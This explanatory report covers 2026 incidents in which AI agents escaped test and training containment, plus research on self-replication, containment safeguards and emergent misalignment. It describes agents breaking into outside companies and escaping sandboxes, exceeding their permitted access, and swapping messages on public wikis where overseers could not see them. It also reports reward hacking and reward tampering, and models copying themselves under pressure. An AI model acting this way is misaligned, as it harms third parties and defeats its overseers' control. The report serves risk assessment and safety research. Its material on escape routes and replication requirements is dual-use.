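Irregular published a review on 14 August. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) criticises the review for giving no total for the attacks on real systems. Alan Woodward, the cybersecurity professor who also commented on the OpenAI intrusion, accused Irregular of "marketing spin" and of making several break-ins sound like one. Irregular says that Google's cases had the same cause as those already reported and that it has fixed all known faults. The developers' statements give a rough count of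 eight affected organisations, plus those in Anthropic's January incident: three in Anthropic's first three incidents, three in Google's, and one each in Meta's and OpenAI's. The true number may be lower if models from different developers attacked the same company.

### Training and internal use

Agents have also reached outside systems during work that nobody regarded as a hacking test. In September, researchers outside OpenAI reported that its agents had used public wikis as message boards. The agents were apparently doing web research tasks with controlled internet access. This access was meant for reading the web, but it also let them write on sites that accept edits from anyone. They worked out that they could edit the wikis, and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. Test edits on one site began on 11 May, the same week that other OpenAI agents began leaving notes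 in the company's package service.

Three of the same researchers then reported that in May, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and found edits by OpenAI agents, failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. These cases were not public for at least four months, until outsiders revealed them.

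OpenAI's agents also got into data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. This is potentially more serious than vandalism on a wiki, because the records are private and people who have seen them can't be made to forget them. According to a report by Victoria Kim from the Australian parliament, which Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said the company had since added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately and stop training if a model goes online in a way it should not. Kwon's remark suggests the agents were in training at the time and OpenAI lacked this monitoring.

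On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got out during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This was minor compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is troubling because it happened two months later, when OpenAI was already strengthening its containment. OpenAI responded much faster this time. It stopped the training run, and by 25 September it had disclosed the incident and paused other work with its most capable models.

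The total number of such cases is unknown. *What Also Happened*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it has notified dozens of third parties. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may turn out to be trivial or to have stayed inside the companies.

Two disclosures in October show how uncertain individual cases can be. 444.hu's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes failed attempts to break into a Canadian and an American government website. Transluce, the research company that reported the attempts, recognised methods previously attributed to OpenAI's agents but could not firmly connect these attempts to OpenAI. Anthropic then disclosed that its own agents had been active on websites it did not name.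 Two sources told The New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, all of them incomplete, and that the department did not process them. The form was open to the public, so the agents did not need to break in, but officials could have spent time on applicants who did not exist.

### Whether weights left or a model copied itself

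None of the accounts of these incidents, or of the July intrusion, describes a model's weights leaving its developer or a model copying itself to another machine. Anthropic states directly that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in the first three incidents. For most of the other cases, the only evidence that this didn't happen is that no one reported it, which is weaker evidence than a direct statement.

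Anthropic made this outcome less likely by running its evaluations on separate machines without access to its sensitive internal systems, so an agent that got online from there was no closer to the weights. Training inside a developer's own network may offer less separation. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents took over one of its research machines.

Harmful behaviour could also spread between agents without any weights being copied. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison quotes, points out that the notes OpenAI's agents left for one another changed what the recipients did. He describes a hypothetical case in which such messages travel by email or shared documents between people's personal agents, and argues that they would then have the ingredients of a worm. The instructions could spread while every agent stayed on its original machine.

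### Routes and missing safeguards

| Route | Cases | What the operators believed | What was true | Main safeguard missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection left open by mistake | Anthropic's four incidents | The test machines had no internet access | The machines were online | A check of every outbound path before the run |
| Access granted and scope exceeded | AISI; Trajectory Labs | AISI expected agents to use the internet only to get tools; Trajectory Labs later expected a local copy to keep them off the live site | Agents acted against outsiders and returned to the live site | Enforced limits on destinations, and live monitoring that can stop a run |
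| Outside tester shared by several developers | Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tests at Irregular | The tester had sealed its exercises | One fault exposed tests by four developers | A separate check of the tester's network by each developer |
| Training and internal use | Medicare; OpenAI's September incident; the public wikis | Network limits would keep agents to their tasks | Agents got past the limits or used permitted access to write to outside sites | Monitoring of training runs that can stop an agent at once, and control over what it may send |

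## Judging what escaped software could do

The damage from a release depends on how far the software spreads and how much harm it does on each machine it reaches. Anyone planning a run should estimate these separately, because some software spreads widely and damages almost nothing, while a single agent can do serious harm from one machine. In the incidents of 2026, as far as anyone has reported, agents acted on outside systems without copying themselves onto them. Self-propagating software could spread much further. Computer worms have copied themselves between machines since the 1970s, and several did things their makers had not intended.

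### Three worms that outran their makers

Researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) wrote some of the earliest worms to do useful work. The centre had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and many stood idle at night. Shoch and Hupp (1980) first described the programs in *Notes on the "Worm" programs*. Each worm consisted of segments that ran on different machines and regularly sent one another status reports. When a segment stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and copied the program to it.

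*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a small worm left running overnight on a few Alto computers. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. Shoch and Hupp suspect that one copy of the worm had become corrupted. Every machine that loaded it crashed at once, so the worm was still short of a segment and moved on to the next machine. Some of the computers were in locked rooms. The two researchers stopped the worm with a network message they had built in for emergencies, which made every segment halt. By then, 100 machines had crashed, and nobody could restart a crashed Alto over the network, so people had to go to each one.

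The harm stopped there because the worms could not destroy users' files. The researchers had designed them without any code for writing to a machine's own disk. Afterwards the researchers added a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. Later worms ran for weeks without trouble.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm onto the early internet in November 1988. It had no emergency stop, and he meant it to spread without attracting attention. Before installing itself, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to fake a positive answer as a defence, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 found that he had underestimated how often copies would check the same machine. A machine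 checked 70 times would have about ten surplus copies. Many computers slowed until they were useless.

The Morris worm is usually estimated to have reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, but this is little better than a guess. It deleted no files. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 for each site. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

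Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, had built-in limits. Its makers designed it to wreck centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The plant's control systems were not on the internet, so the makers relied on the worm spreading between nearby computers to reach them. It spread well beyond the plant. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

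Stuxnet's destructive part ran only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and there are no confirmed reports of physical damage elsewhere. Its makers also gave it an expiry date. Owners of other infected computers still had to find and remove it, and its spread exposed a secret operation, which was presumably a serious setback for whoever ran it.

All three makers misjudged how their code would spread. The harm on each machine was easier to limit because it depended on what the code could do, which the makers of the PARC worms and Stuxnet had restricted in advance. An AI agent has no fixed set of destructive instructions that someone could read beforehand. Its operators can still copy the PARC approach by withholding abilities, for example by denying the agent working passwords and access to valuable data.

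### A model of growth

In a simple model of spread, each running copy makes b new copies a day on average, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of d per day, so a copy lasts 1/d days on average. With N copies running, the total changes at an average rate of (b − d)N a day. Starting from N₀ copies, the average number after t days is N₀ × exp((b − d)t). Each copy produces b new ones a day for 1/d days, so the reproduction number R is b/d.

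The following rates are illustrative, not measured. If b is 0.5 and d is 0.25, R is 2 and the number of copies doubles about every 2.8 days, so one copy becomes about 1,800 in a month. If defenders raise d to 1, R falls to 0.5, the number halves about every 1.4 days and the outbreak dies out. The speed of spread depends on the sizes of b and d as well as their ratio. If the original b and d were both ten times lower, R would still be 2, but doubling would take four weeks, which would give people far more time to react.

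When there are only a few copies, they can all die out by chance even if R is above one. In this model, the probability of that is d/b for a single starting copy, or one half in the first example. With ten copies at the start, it is about one in a thousand. If an escaped program disappears by itself, that is therefore weak evidence that the next one will too.

The longer an outbreak goes unnoticed, the longer it takes to reverse. Suppose that b is 0.5 and nobody notices or removes any copies for 14 days. One copy becomes about 1,100. If defenders then achieve a removal rate of 1, they need another 14 days to bring the average down to one copy. If they notice after three days, there are four or five copies, and the same removal rate brings the average down to one in three days. AISI took three days to notice its agents' activity in July, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January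 incident.

Records of past outbreaks give a rough idea of realistic removal rates. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) cites figures for Mirai, a botnet of household devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections were gone after 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice. If the removal rate was constant, d was about 0.18 a day with quarantine and 0.10 with no notice.

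Such a difference could decide the outcome for slow-moving AI software. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, AI systems that spread across household devices might take days to double. At a copying rate of 0.14 per day, they would double in five days if nobody intervened. R would be about 1.4 without quarantine and about 0.8 with it, low enough for the outbreak to shrink. This calculation is probably too optimistic, since restarting a device removes Mirai, and software that survived a restart would last longer. Quarantine also requires the provider to recognise which customers have infected devices.

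Growth eventually slows as vulnerable machines run out, but there can be many of them. Kimwolf, another botnet, infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. At one doubling every 2.8 days, a single copy would need about two months to reach that number. A fix reduces the number of vulnerable machines only if owners install it. A reader commenting on *AI Worm* (Schneier, 2026) recalls that a fix for the weakness behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive worms of 2017, had been available for months before either struck.

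The model also assumes that the original source has stopped. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) examines the case where it is still running. Suppose an agent is allowed to copy itself to share out a large task, and a small fraction of the copies start up outside the permitted environment. These unauthorised copies can accumulate even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average. With b at 0.5, d at 1 and ten new escapes a day, their number settles at 20. If the authorised population keeps growing, the number of unauthorised copies can rise without limit, even though every escaped line eventually dies out. An operator therefore has to stop the original run even when R outside the permitted environment is safely below one.

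Cadotte also proves that testing each kind of agent alone can mislead. Suppose there are two kinds, and an agent of either kind leaves on average half a successor of its own kind and helps the other kind produce three quarters of a successor. Each kind would die out alone, but together they grow by a quarter each generation. The results concern idealised populations, and Cadotte acknowledges that applying them requires evidence about how real agents reproduce. They still give testers a reason to run different agents together before assuming that separate tests show how the agents would behave in combination.

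### What AI software needs in order to persist

An escaped AI system needs a model, computing power, money for anything it cannot get free, and some way to avoid removal. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) ranks agents by how independently they could operate, and uses the same condition for persistence as the growth model. An agent that treats every machine as disposable can persist if it starts new copies faster than people take them down. An agent at the highest rank would also earn enough to cover its expenses and adapt its software as circumstances changed.

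If the system has to copy its model to another machine, the model is its most demanding requirement. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. Sending that much data at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, and few machines could run the model once it arrived. Small models are much easier to move. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model in a 768-megabyte file, which would take about a minute to send at the same speed. It ran on a cheap home computer with four gigabytes of memory. But when Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control, it issued a command for a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One informal trial proves little, but a model small enough to run almost anywhere may be too unreliable to do much after it is copied.

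A program can avoid this problem by leaving the model where it is and calling a commercial service over the internet. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents that copy only their instructions and supporting software in this way. Such a program is small and can use a very capable model from the start. The company providing the service can close the program's account, but it might have trouble finding every account if the program used ones stolen from many customers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as copying the weights, the application code and the environment in which they run, which excludes these programs, but a hazard estimate should include them.

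| What spreads | What each new machine must provide | Where defenders can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary worm written by an agent | The weakness that the worm exploits | Each vulnerable machine |
| A program that calls a commercial model | An internet connection and a working account | The company that runs the model, and each machine |
| A program with a small model | Enough memory for the model, perhaps shared across several devices | Each machine, or its internet provider |
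| A program with a large model | Specialised processors and about a terabyte of storage | Data centres and other owners of large computers |

Money and accounts can be harder to get than computing power. Failed attempts to open accounts took up most of Mythos 5's long run in Anthropic's evaluation. The operator of a test can accidentally provide money and account access by starting the agent with a funded cloud account or a key to a paid model service.

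### What replication tests have found

Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI built *RepliBench* (2025) to measure these requirements one at a time. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out, copying the model onto other computers and staying there for long periods. None of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving fast.

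The tests ran in a sandbox, and AISI used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could. This design is better for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A model that consistently fails a step every route requires probably cannot complete the whole process, but one that passes every step separately may still fail to combine them. AISI repeated the tests on the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 and reported in its trends report that several of the abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* accurately described the same results as fast increases in self-replication capabilities, but left out that qualification.

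Researchers then began to test the whole process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the research organisation Palisade Research, gave agents a network of deliberately vulnerable machines. An agent had to break into one and start a working copy there, with the model's weights, the instructions and the supporting software. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both were installing Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own weights. Agents running on Qwen models did copy themselves. One with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the weakness, and a newer one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33%. A successful copy could then attack another machine.

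The smaller Qwen model's result matters because the model needed only one specialised processor. Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to the hazard across model generations. Specialists interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI running wild. The two concerns overlap when estimating what an accidental release could do, because the same ability determines how far the software can get, whoever started it.

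In another worm experiment, the agent found a weakness in about 80% of cases, exploited it in 53% of those and then copied itself in 88% of those, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Because it could fail at each stage, its overall success rate was about 37%, the product of the three rates. The researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the copying stage, so an agent without them would probably have done worse.

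On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published the most recent of these tests, a test of whether AI software could run on cheap household devices instead of in data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the company tested two parts of the problem separately. In the first, a model with nine billion parameters set up a working model server on eight of nine types of hardware. In the second, Anthropic's researchers spread a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. That model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about seven hours.

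The second part tested spreading across eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. But GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices, so it stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. The researchers had also left a way into each device open, so Anthropic treats the results as an upper bound on real-world success.

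Therefore, no model that fit on the devices could manage the whole process reliably, although some larger models could. Anthropic's report, which Saxton quotes, says, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The company expects the gap to close quickly. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's projection that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that versions carrying their own weights will follow soon after. Because the test left out the break-in, this projection is better evidence of when small models will pass the test than of when such software could survive on real devices.

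*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in October. It called autonomous replication speculative and the evidence conflicting. An experiment by Pan and colleagues provided weak evidence for the ability, and *RepliBench* provided weak evidence against it. Neither showed an agent sustaining itself without human help while it acquired resources and avoided detection, and the later tests haven't shown this either. But the review considered only those two studies, both from 2025. Palisade's results have since made it hard to dispute the narrower claim that agents can break into a vulnerable machine and start a working copy there.

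All these tests measure whether a system can replicate when someone asks it to, not whether it would try unasked. Palisade's paper cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which more than half of the models attempted to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a similar set-up, in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the agent's services to free resources. Copying itself to keep a service running can be a sensible way for a model to do its assigned task, so these attempts don't necessarily show that it values its own survival. But testers can't assume that a model won't copy itself just because nobody asked it to.

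### From test results to an estimate

The reproduction number (R) of escaped software is the average number of new copies each copy makes, which depends on both the success rate measured in replication tests and the number of attempts each copy makes. If 81% of attempts succeed but each copy makes only one before someone removes it, R is 0.81 and the outbreak dies out. If a weaker model succeeds in only 33% of attempts but each copy has time for five, R is about 1.65 and the outbreak can grow. The number of attempts depends on how long copies survive and how many vulnerable machines they can find. Researchers ran the tests on networks they had built for the purpose, so the results give little information about either.

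A team can begin by asking which of the four requirements the planned run would give the agent and which the agent could plausibly obtain. An agent that cannot reach its own weights cannot copy itself in full, but it could install an open-weight model, as Palisade's agents did, or write an ordinary worm. For each route that remains, the team needs a range for b and d. The low end for d should assume that nobody notices for days, because that has already happened.

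A team should estimate the harm on each machine separately, based on the most sensitive thing the software could reach there. A hijacked TV box mainly provides computing power, whereas a hospital server contains records that nobody can make private again once they leak. The team should count this harm in full even when R is close to zero. The July intrusion into Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents but required no copying, because OpenAI had already started them.

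An average can hide the cases that matter most. If 99 releases in 100 fizzle out and the other spreads to 100,000 machines, the average is about 1,000 machines. A plan to clean up 1,000 machines would be excessive for almost every release and far too small for the one that spread. The team therefore has to report the bad case and what it would take to stop it, as well as the average.

### Consequences that nobody listed

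An estimate of this kind covers only the routes that somebody thought of. In a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton asked why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. He gave ignorance as one cause and error as another, especially the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A third, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the intended result so much that one does not consider other results. He added that basic values can commit people to an action whatever its consequences, and that a public prediction can change behaviour so that the prediction fails.

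Morris's mistake was mostly error in this sense. He thought about how administrators would resist his worm but misjudged how it would behave on a busy network. OpenAI's quick restart of its cyber evaluations on 7 July may be an example of the third cause, although the company has not explained how it weighed the delay. Merton's last point applies to warnings like Anthropic's. If owners secure their devices because of the projection, it may turn out to be wrong but still have been useful.

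Merton's remedies would be more knowledge and clearer thinking. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that these are not enough for some technologies. He wrote after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, in which a valve stuck open while an indicator led the operators to think it had closed. He argued that small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, since they also add connections that can fail.

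The design of the PARC worms shows the first property on a small scale. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a two-segment worm on a network that is temporarily split in half. Each segment would treat the other as lost and start a replacement, so there would be two worms after reconnection, even though every part had followed its rules. OpenAI's package service was similarly complex, since a fault in one mundane component had consequences in several places. Hugging Face showed tight coupling, as the intrusion spread through several groups of machines within hours. Behaviour that emerges from many agents interacting makes such systems even harder to predict.

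Perrow's theory is weak as a planning tool because it gives no accident rate, and a prediction that accidents will happen "sooner or later" is compatible with almost any record. People also tend to judge how complex a system was after it has failed. A team can infer from the theory that its list of routes is probably incomplete, but can't use it to estimate how much risk remains.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. On American aircraft carriers, crews launch and land jets at short intervals on a crowded deck, and many of the sailors are young and soon move on. The researchers attributed the good record to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes and letting whoever sees a problem act on it. Even the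 most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. A similar rule might have made a difference at OpenAI on 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue.

The carrier example may be of limited use to AI developers. Carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times and usually see an error at once. AI developers replace their models every few months and have discovered some accidental releases long afterwards, so they have much less experience to learn from. The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records, so it is hard to tell from its studies how much of their success was due to luck.

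The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The organisation responsible for them had as much reason as any to be highly reliable, and it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. But Sagan found a long series of near misses, some involving the safety systems themselves, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. His cases weaken the claim that good organisation is enough to prevent accidents, though they do not show that it makes no difference. In a hazard estimate, a team can reasonably assume that its staff will respond quickly if it has timed them in realistic drills, including some at night and some in which the alarm fails. Without such drills, it should use the slower response times from the incidents of 2026.

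## How far behaviour can be predicted before a run

A hazard estimate covers what software could do if it got out, but a team also wants to know what the software is likely to do once it is running. Explanations of why this is hard to predict often use the word "emergent", which researchers apply to three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a capability appears abruptly as models get larger. The second is that training a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody planned. The third is that many agents together do something that none of them would do alone.

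### Sudden jumps in capability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, small models did no better than chance, and scores rose well above chance only in models that passed a certain size or amount of training computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples, and *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, mentions a list of 137 such abilities. Wei and colleagues conceded that there were few compelling explanations for the pattern. If the pattern holds generally, developers can learn little from testing today's model about what the next one can do.

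Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the scoring. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. As p climbs from 0.8 to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 in successive models, the success rate goes from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. The score rises sharply although the underlying skill improves gradually. Small tests can make the jump look more sudden by missing low success rates. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has about an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions.

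The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes part of this reply. Changing the metric removed the jumps for three tasks in one family of models, Google's LaMDA, but the survey denies that the redrawn graphs show the claimed abilities "evaporating". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a different objection from Du and colleagues, who compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during its basic training. On certain tasks, an ability appeared only when the loss fell below a threshold, even when they scored the answers on a continuous scale.

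Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some papers call an ability emergent just because developers never trained for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. It also describes one possible explanation for such abilities, which is that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and following instructions. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

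The dispute has limited importance for containment. A break-in either works or fails, so success can jump from one model to the next whichever side is right. But Schaeffer's argument gives testers a reason to measure the success rate of each step separately, as *RepliBench* did for self-replication. Developers can also extrapolate loss, which follows a smooth curve. The threshold for a particular ability is harder to forecast, because somebody first has to see a model cross it.

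### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that trained behaviour spreads unexpectedly comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In a *Nature* paper, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers, such as advice to hire a hitman, to questions unrelated to programming. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with what its developers wanted, compared with none from the original model. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this spread of behaviour emergent misalignment.

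In their control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The harmful content was therefore not enough by itself, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the intention implied by the examples matters more. They also got the effect by fine-tuning on lists of numbers that a model had generated under instructions to be evil, after removing those instructions. The closer a test question was to the format of those lists, the more often the answers were misaligned.

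Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment in many models, including by training on bad medical, financial and legal advice, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o. The strength of the effect is hard to forecast, though. Earlier work found more misalignment in larger models, except in one model family. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size. For each of eight bad behaviours, they measured how much of the gap between the starting rate and the worst possible rate fine-tuning closed, so a rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

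Both extremes may have ordinary explanations. The fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model's unusual architecture untouched, and the Ministral model lost some general ability, which can look like misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between repeats. Their finding about tests is still troubling. Models that they fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions most studies use, so a team that used only those questions would have reported no effect, but a broader test found that the models had become more discriminatory.

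*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small features of the training data could change the conclusion. A difference in response length accounted for most of the effect when a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

Researchers have made some progress towards forecasting the effects of fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, on test questions before any fine-tuning, and used them to predict how well-aligned the answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to a small part of the activations that already exists before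 fine-tuning. Blocking that part throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced rates of up to 45.4%. These methods may let developers estimate the effect of a planned fine-tuning. However, they require access to the model's internals and the right test questions, and it is unclear whether they would pass the kind of check that *An Emergent Mirage* applied.

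### The experiment with 80 exploitable environments

Betley's examples showed a model bad behaviour directly. Developers more often teach it by accident through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for its results. If the scoring has a loophole, training rewards the model for using it. To test where this could lead, researchers at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own training environments, all with known loopholes (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*).

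They then put the model through simulated hacking tests in which another AI model invented the result of every command. The tested model broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked simulated outside companies to get an answer key. In one scenario based on the AISI incident, the model was told that nothing outside the test was in scope, but it attacked third-party systems even after describing them as real. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons.

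Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack. Anthropic also ran the simulations on several of its publicly available models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change in this model. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, which has a lower concentration of loopholes. Loopholes are still not rare in ordinary training, however. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

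The model looked well-behaved in tests without a clear grader or a way to earn reward by misbehaving, which is the more worrying result for predicting behaviour. Qi and colleagues say that normal behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

Researchers outside Anthropic have had trouble reproducing the spread from reward hacking to general misalignment that the company reported in 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* notes that outsiders lack the weights of Anthropic's models and the details of their training, and reports a reproduction with open models. Those models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned in other ways, according to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026). Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks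 with loopholes. Both models often cheated, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but scored close to zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour such as sabotage. Both did become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned directly on bad examples.

The two results conflict less than their titles imply. Both teams found models that pursued a visible reward and behaved normally when there was none. Yudelson and Ivanov tested mostly for character, sabotage and reward-seeking, whereas Anthropic's most alarming results came from simulated break-ins in which the model was scored. A reader claimed in a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post that several other groups had failed to produce broad misalignment through reward hacking and never published. If so, the published results overstate how reliably reward hacking causes it. Reward hacking in training is best treated as a risk factor, though nobody can yet calculate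 its effect on a particular model.

Anthropic faced this uncertainty with Mythos 5. It trained two versions, one with tasks early in training designed to teach the model to accept failure and respect boundaries, and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake, and says it saw nothing in its pre-release tests to suggest misbehaviour as severe as what followed.

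### Groups of agents

The main evidence for group effects is observational. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents collaborated by sharing discoveries and dividing up an attack. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same agents attempted the same tasks without a way to communicate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Communication between agents can increase the number that escape even if it changes no agent's inclinations. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. On average, one agent finds it. If the agents are isolated, only that agent can leave, but if they share notes, the other 999 can use the same route. A tester who tried 100 agents separately would have about a 90% chance of seeing none get out.

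Notes left by other agents may also change what an agent does. In one of the simulations by Qi and colleagues, the reward-hacking model read messages from an earlier agent that had considered an attack on Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. The messages gave the model a plan for the attack, which it carried out. Anthropic's ordinary production models did not attack Hugging Face in a similar simulation that also contained notes from other agents, so the effect probably depends on how the model reading the notes was trained. A team that examines each agent separately will miss this effect because, like the accidents that Perrow studied, it arises from interactions between parts.

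### Simulated replications of real incidents

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic simulated some of their conditions. One scenario was a faulty capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time. Another scenario consisted of ordinary coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary.

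| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 does badly on both, which fits its record in the real incidents. Otherwise, the two columns rank the models quite differently. Mythos 5.1 has the third-highest rate in the hacking exercise and the lowest in the coding tasks. Since the results of one simulation are such a poor guide to the other, neither can be expected to give an accurate rate for real systems. In a third simulation, based on the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained on exploitable environments did so in 38% of runs.

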